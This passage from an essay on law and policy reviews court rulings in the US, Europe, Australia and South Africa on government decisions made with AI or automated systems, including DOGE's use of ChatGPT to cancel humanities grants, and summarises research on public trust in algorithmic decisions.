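ChatGPT's written answers also made the case much easier to prove. If DOGE had used a trained classifier that scored each grant from 0 to 100, it might have penalised the same subjects, but the plaintiffs would have had little more evidence than the pattern of cancellations and Fox's list of search terms. A pattern is usually not enough, because plaintiffs who allege discrimination under the US Constitution have to prove that it was intentional. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, calls evidence as direct as ChatGPT's answers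 extremely rare. A model that only produces scores could therefore let an agency discriminate with less risk of losing in court.

### Which claims the court decided

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because they punished grant holders for their perceived views and their association with the previous administration. They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. And DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. The last ground would have applied even if DOGE had assessed every grant carefully and by hand.

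McMahon didn't decide whether the cuts were arbitrary and capricious under the APA, though accounts of the case can give that impression. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the plaintiffs had made that argument, and the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* says that the association and its partners won "on all counts". They did, but by then only the other group of plaintiffs, led by the Authors Guild, still had an APA claim. McMahon left that claim undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims, and because winning it would have gained the plaintiffs nothing more. She did write that DOGE's classifications would fail even the most lenient equal-protection test, which asks whether a distinction is "arbitrary or irrational", but that is a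 different legal question.

The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether a language model's answers can support the kind of explanation State Farm requires, but it is more informative about disclosure. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none mentioned AI. McMahon found the record incomplete and ordered the government to supplement it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including those that showed how DOGE had used ChatGPT. If she had accepted the first set, the court might never have learned that a model was involved.

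It is unclear whether the government has appealed. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* mentions only an appeal by the plaintiffs, over NEH offices and programmes that the government closed. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in a related case over grants to University of California researchers. That left in place a ruling that the cuts were probably unconstitutional, but did not settle any question about AI.

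Ascher concludes that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review the results. He warns that agencies that rely on them too heavily risk acting arbitrarily. That seems right as advice, but it remains a prediction about how courts will apply the APA.

### When nobody made the decision

Other tribunals have refused to let an organisation blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

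An Australian case went the other way. In 2014 the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter that appeared to say a lump sum would settle his debt, including the interest. An official had entered details into a template system and hadn't read the letter it produced. Pintarich paid the sum, but the tax office later demanded more interest. In 2018 a majority of the appeal judges held that the letter wasn't a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. One judge dissented, pointing out that automated systems increasingly make decisions without that kind of human thought.

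These rulings are compatible, since they come from different countries and areas of law. But if courts followed the Australian approach with AI, an agency could enforce a model's output when that suited it and disown it otherwise. A firm that received a licence by automated letter could find out a year later that the licence had never been granted. The NEH ruling offers better protection, although in that case officials had clearly adopted what the model wrote. A legislature could remove the doubt with a law stating that an agency's automated output counts as the agency's decision.

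### What European law requires people to be told

The French Constitutional Council has come closest to making opacity itself unlawful. In 2018 it approved a data-protection law that let public bodies make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The condition was that the public body must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied in their case. A public body therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. It also can't rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it can't disclose without revealing a protected secret.

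A locked neural network doesn't revise its own rules, so the explicit ban doesn't cover it. But it would probably fail the requirement for a detailed explanation, unless a court accepted a post-hoc explanation as detailed enough. The Council's conditions apply only when the algorithm alone decides, so an agency can avoid them by having an official make the decision, even if her review catches few of the model's mistakes.

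The EU's Court of Justice requires a kind of explanation that an opaque model can more easily provide. In a case it decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated them a poor risk. EU data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court ruled that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the person's data into the result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

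The agency in the waste-site example could do this without understanding its model, by telling the applicant what the score would have been without the fire. However, the EU law protects people, not companies, so it would help a sole trader applying for a licence but would not help a limited company.

The court also ruled that a business that considers the information a trade secret must still show it to a regulator or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. In a 2023 case, the court had ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the law can still apply when a human signs off on the final decision.

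Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the French conditions, it applies even when a person makes the final decision. But it covers only certain high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, welfare benefits and border control. Drug approvals and ordinary business licences aren't on the list. The EU has also postponed its main rules for the listed systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

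In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, violated the right to private life because the system was insufficiently transparent and verifiable. SyRI combined data from many agencies to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government wouldn't disclose the risk model or the indicators, so the court couldn't check the government's description of how the system worked or find out whether the model was opaque. The state didn't appeal.

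### A simple rule that refused people who qualified

A South African court ruled against an automated system whose main rule anyone could understand. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the government introduced a monthly grant of R370 (about $23) for people with no income. From 2022 people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government records. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, though other changes in that year's regulations may explain part of the fall.

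The software could treat any bank deposit as income, so someone who borrowed money for a funeral or received money on behalf of a neighbour might lose the grant. People also had to appeal online, which was difficult for many of those the grant was meant to help. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026.

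Wits University presents the case as a warning about AI, including its opacity. The comparison is reasonable, but these faults would have been the same if clerks had applied the rule by hand. Automation made them worse by applying the rule to millions of people without anyone asking what a deposit was for.

| Ruling | Main fault, or what the court would forbid | Would an interpretable model have solved it? |
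|---|---|---|
| US truck drivers' hours, 2007 | Secrecy | No, the agency still had to disclose its method |
| French data-protection law, 2018 | Opacity or secrecy, if the algorithm alone decides | Yes, if the agency could also disclose it |
| Dutch fraud detection, 2020 | Secrecy | Only if the state disclosed it |
| South African grants, 2025 | Error and lack of individual review | No, the rule was already simple |
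| Dun & Bradstreet, 2025 | Secrecy | No, though it would make explaining easier |
| US humanities grants, 2026 | Unlawful grounds, lack of authority and lack of individual review | No |

The French ruling is the only one in the table that would exclude a model mainly because nobody could explain it. This may reflect which cases reach court more than what judges think of opaque models. People can sue over a method they know is secret or a rule they can see is wrong. If an agency discloses an opaque model and publishes good test results, an applicant may not know what to complain about.

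### What makes automated decisions acceptable to the public

People may reject a decision that a court would uphold. Researchers usually study public acceptance by describing an automated decision to people, changing one part of the description, and comparing how fair or trustworthy they think the decision is.

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested trust in algorithmic decisions using stories about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The stories varied in whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether its decision was explained. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the official who used the algorithm. But the effects weren't consistent across the two stories, so an explanation that increases trust in visa decisions may not do so in fraud investigations.

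Laszlo Horvath and colleagues (2023) asked people in Britain about AI systems for processing visas and parking permits, which are closer to licensing than the subjects of most such research. People were more willing to accept a system if it was accurate, more transparent and cheaper, and if they could appeal against its decisions. More human involvement also tended to increase acceptance, though for parking permits people preferred officials to have only limited discretion. Human involvement did little to make up for a system's faults, such as inaccuracy.

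Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson (2024) had about 9,000 people in the United States choose from pairs of decision-makers for bank loans or for releasing defendants before trial. Each decision-maker was either a person or an algorithm, with stated error rates. People gave each kind of error much the same weight whether a human or an algorithm made it, which is some evidence against the idea that the public holds machines to a different standard of accuracy. When performance was equal, they tended to prefer the human, partly because some expected humans to do better in real life.

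Reassurance from the government may do little to increase trust in its AI. Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments in which people read about measures to make a government AI project ethical, such as human oversight and checks for discrimination. The information had little or no effect on their trust or support for the project. Their existing trust in government and in AI predicted their answers much better. These results are hard to reconcile with Horvath's on human involvement, unless people respond to specific features when comparing systems but mostly ignore general assurances about a single system.

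Surveys give some support to the view that trust depends on institutions. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. But Kleizen's experiments suggest that people's answers don't show what would actually reassure them.

People's acceptance of a decision does not show that it deserves trust. Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) found that human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. In an experiment with 590 people by Ruotong Wang and colleagues (2020), participants rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was stronger than that of being told the algorithm was very biased against particular groups. A small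 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

An agency that wanted only acceptance could therefore add a reviewer who approves every decision and send letters that don't explain the reasons. Formally, people were involved at several stages of cancelling the humanities grants, including two officials who chose which grants to cancel and an acting chairman whose name was on the letters.

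People in these experiments also have nothing at stake. Someone who has lost a licence may care much more about the reasons than someone who reads about such a loss in a survey, and may be much less impressed by the model's average accuracy.

### Questions no court has decided

No American court seems to have ruled on whether good test results can be a "satisfactory explanation" when nobody understands how the model works. The NEH case might have come close if the judge had reached the APA claim, but there were no test results to support the use of ChatGPT. The question would be clearer if an agency had thoroughly tested an opaque model for the exact use in dispute and then relied on it to refuse someone.

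If that case arose, the court would also have to decide how far to defer to the agency. In a 1983 case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise. Calo and Citron's argument suggests the reply that officials who can't explain a model aren't using their own expertise when they follow it. An agency could answer that choosing and testing the model took plenty of expertise, and neither argument is obviously right.

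The trucking case requires agencies to disclose a model's method, but it isn't clear what they must disclose about a language model. They would presumably have to provide at least the exact question and the model's version. The training data may belong to a supplier that refuses to release it. The supplier may also have withdrawn that version by the time of the trial, so neither side could rerun the decision to test the agency's account. A court might treat such a record as incomplete, as McMahon did with the 27 documents, or it might accept that the agency has disclosed everything it holds.

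European courts have not yet settled how accurate an explanation must be. The Court of Justice wants an explanation of the principles "actually" applied, but a post-hoc explanation may only approximate them. A court could accept an approximation that correctly identifies the facts that decided the person's case, or it could insist on a model whose principles the agency can state exactly. Insisting on such a model would come close to Rudin's position.

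It is also unclear how much an official must do before a decision no longer counts as automated. The 2023 credit-score ruling suggests that courts will look at how strongly the decision depends on the score, but it gives no way to measure this. One possible measure is how often reviewers disagree with the model. But a reviewer who rarely disagrees with a very accurate model may be doing her job well, so a court would also need to know how many of the model's mistakes she catches.

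All these cases involve an agency's own use of a model. Courts may also have to judge a regulator that relied on a company's model, for example if a patient or a rival manufacturer challenged a drug approval that depended on AIM-NASH scores. The regulator could point to the validation studies and to the pathologist who reviewed each score. The challenger might reply that the pathologist had seen the software's score before giving her own, and the court would have to decide whether her review was still an independent check.
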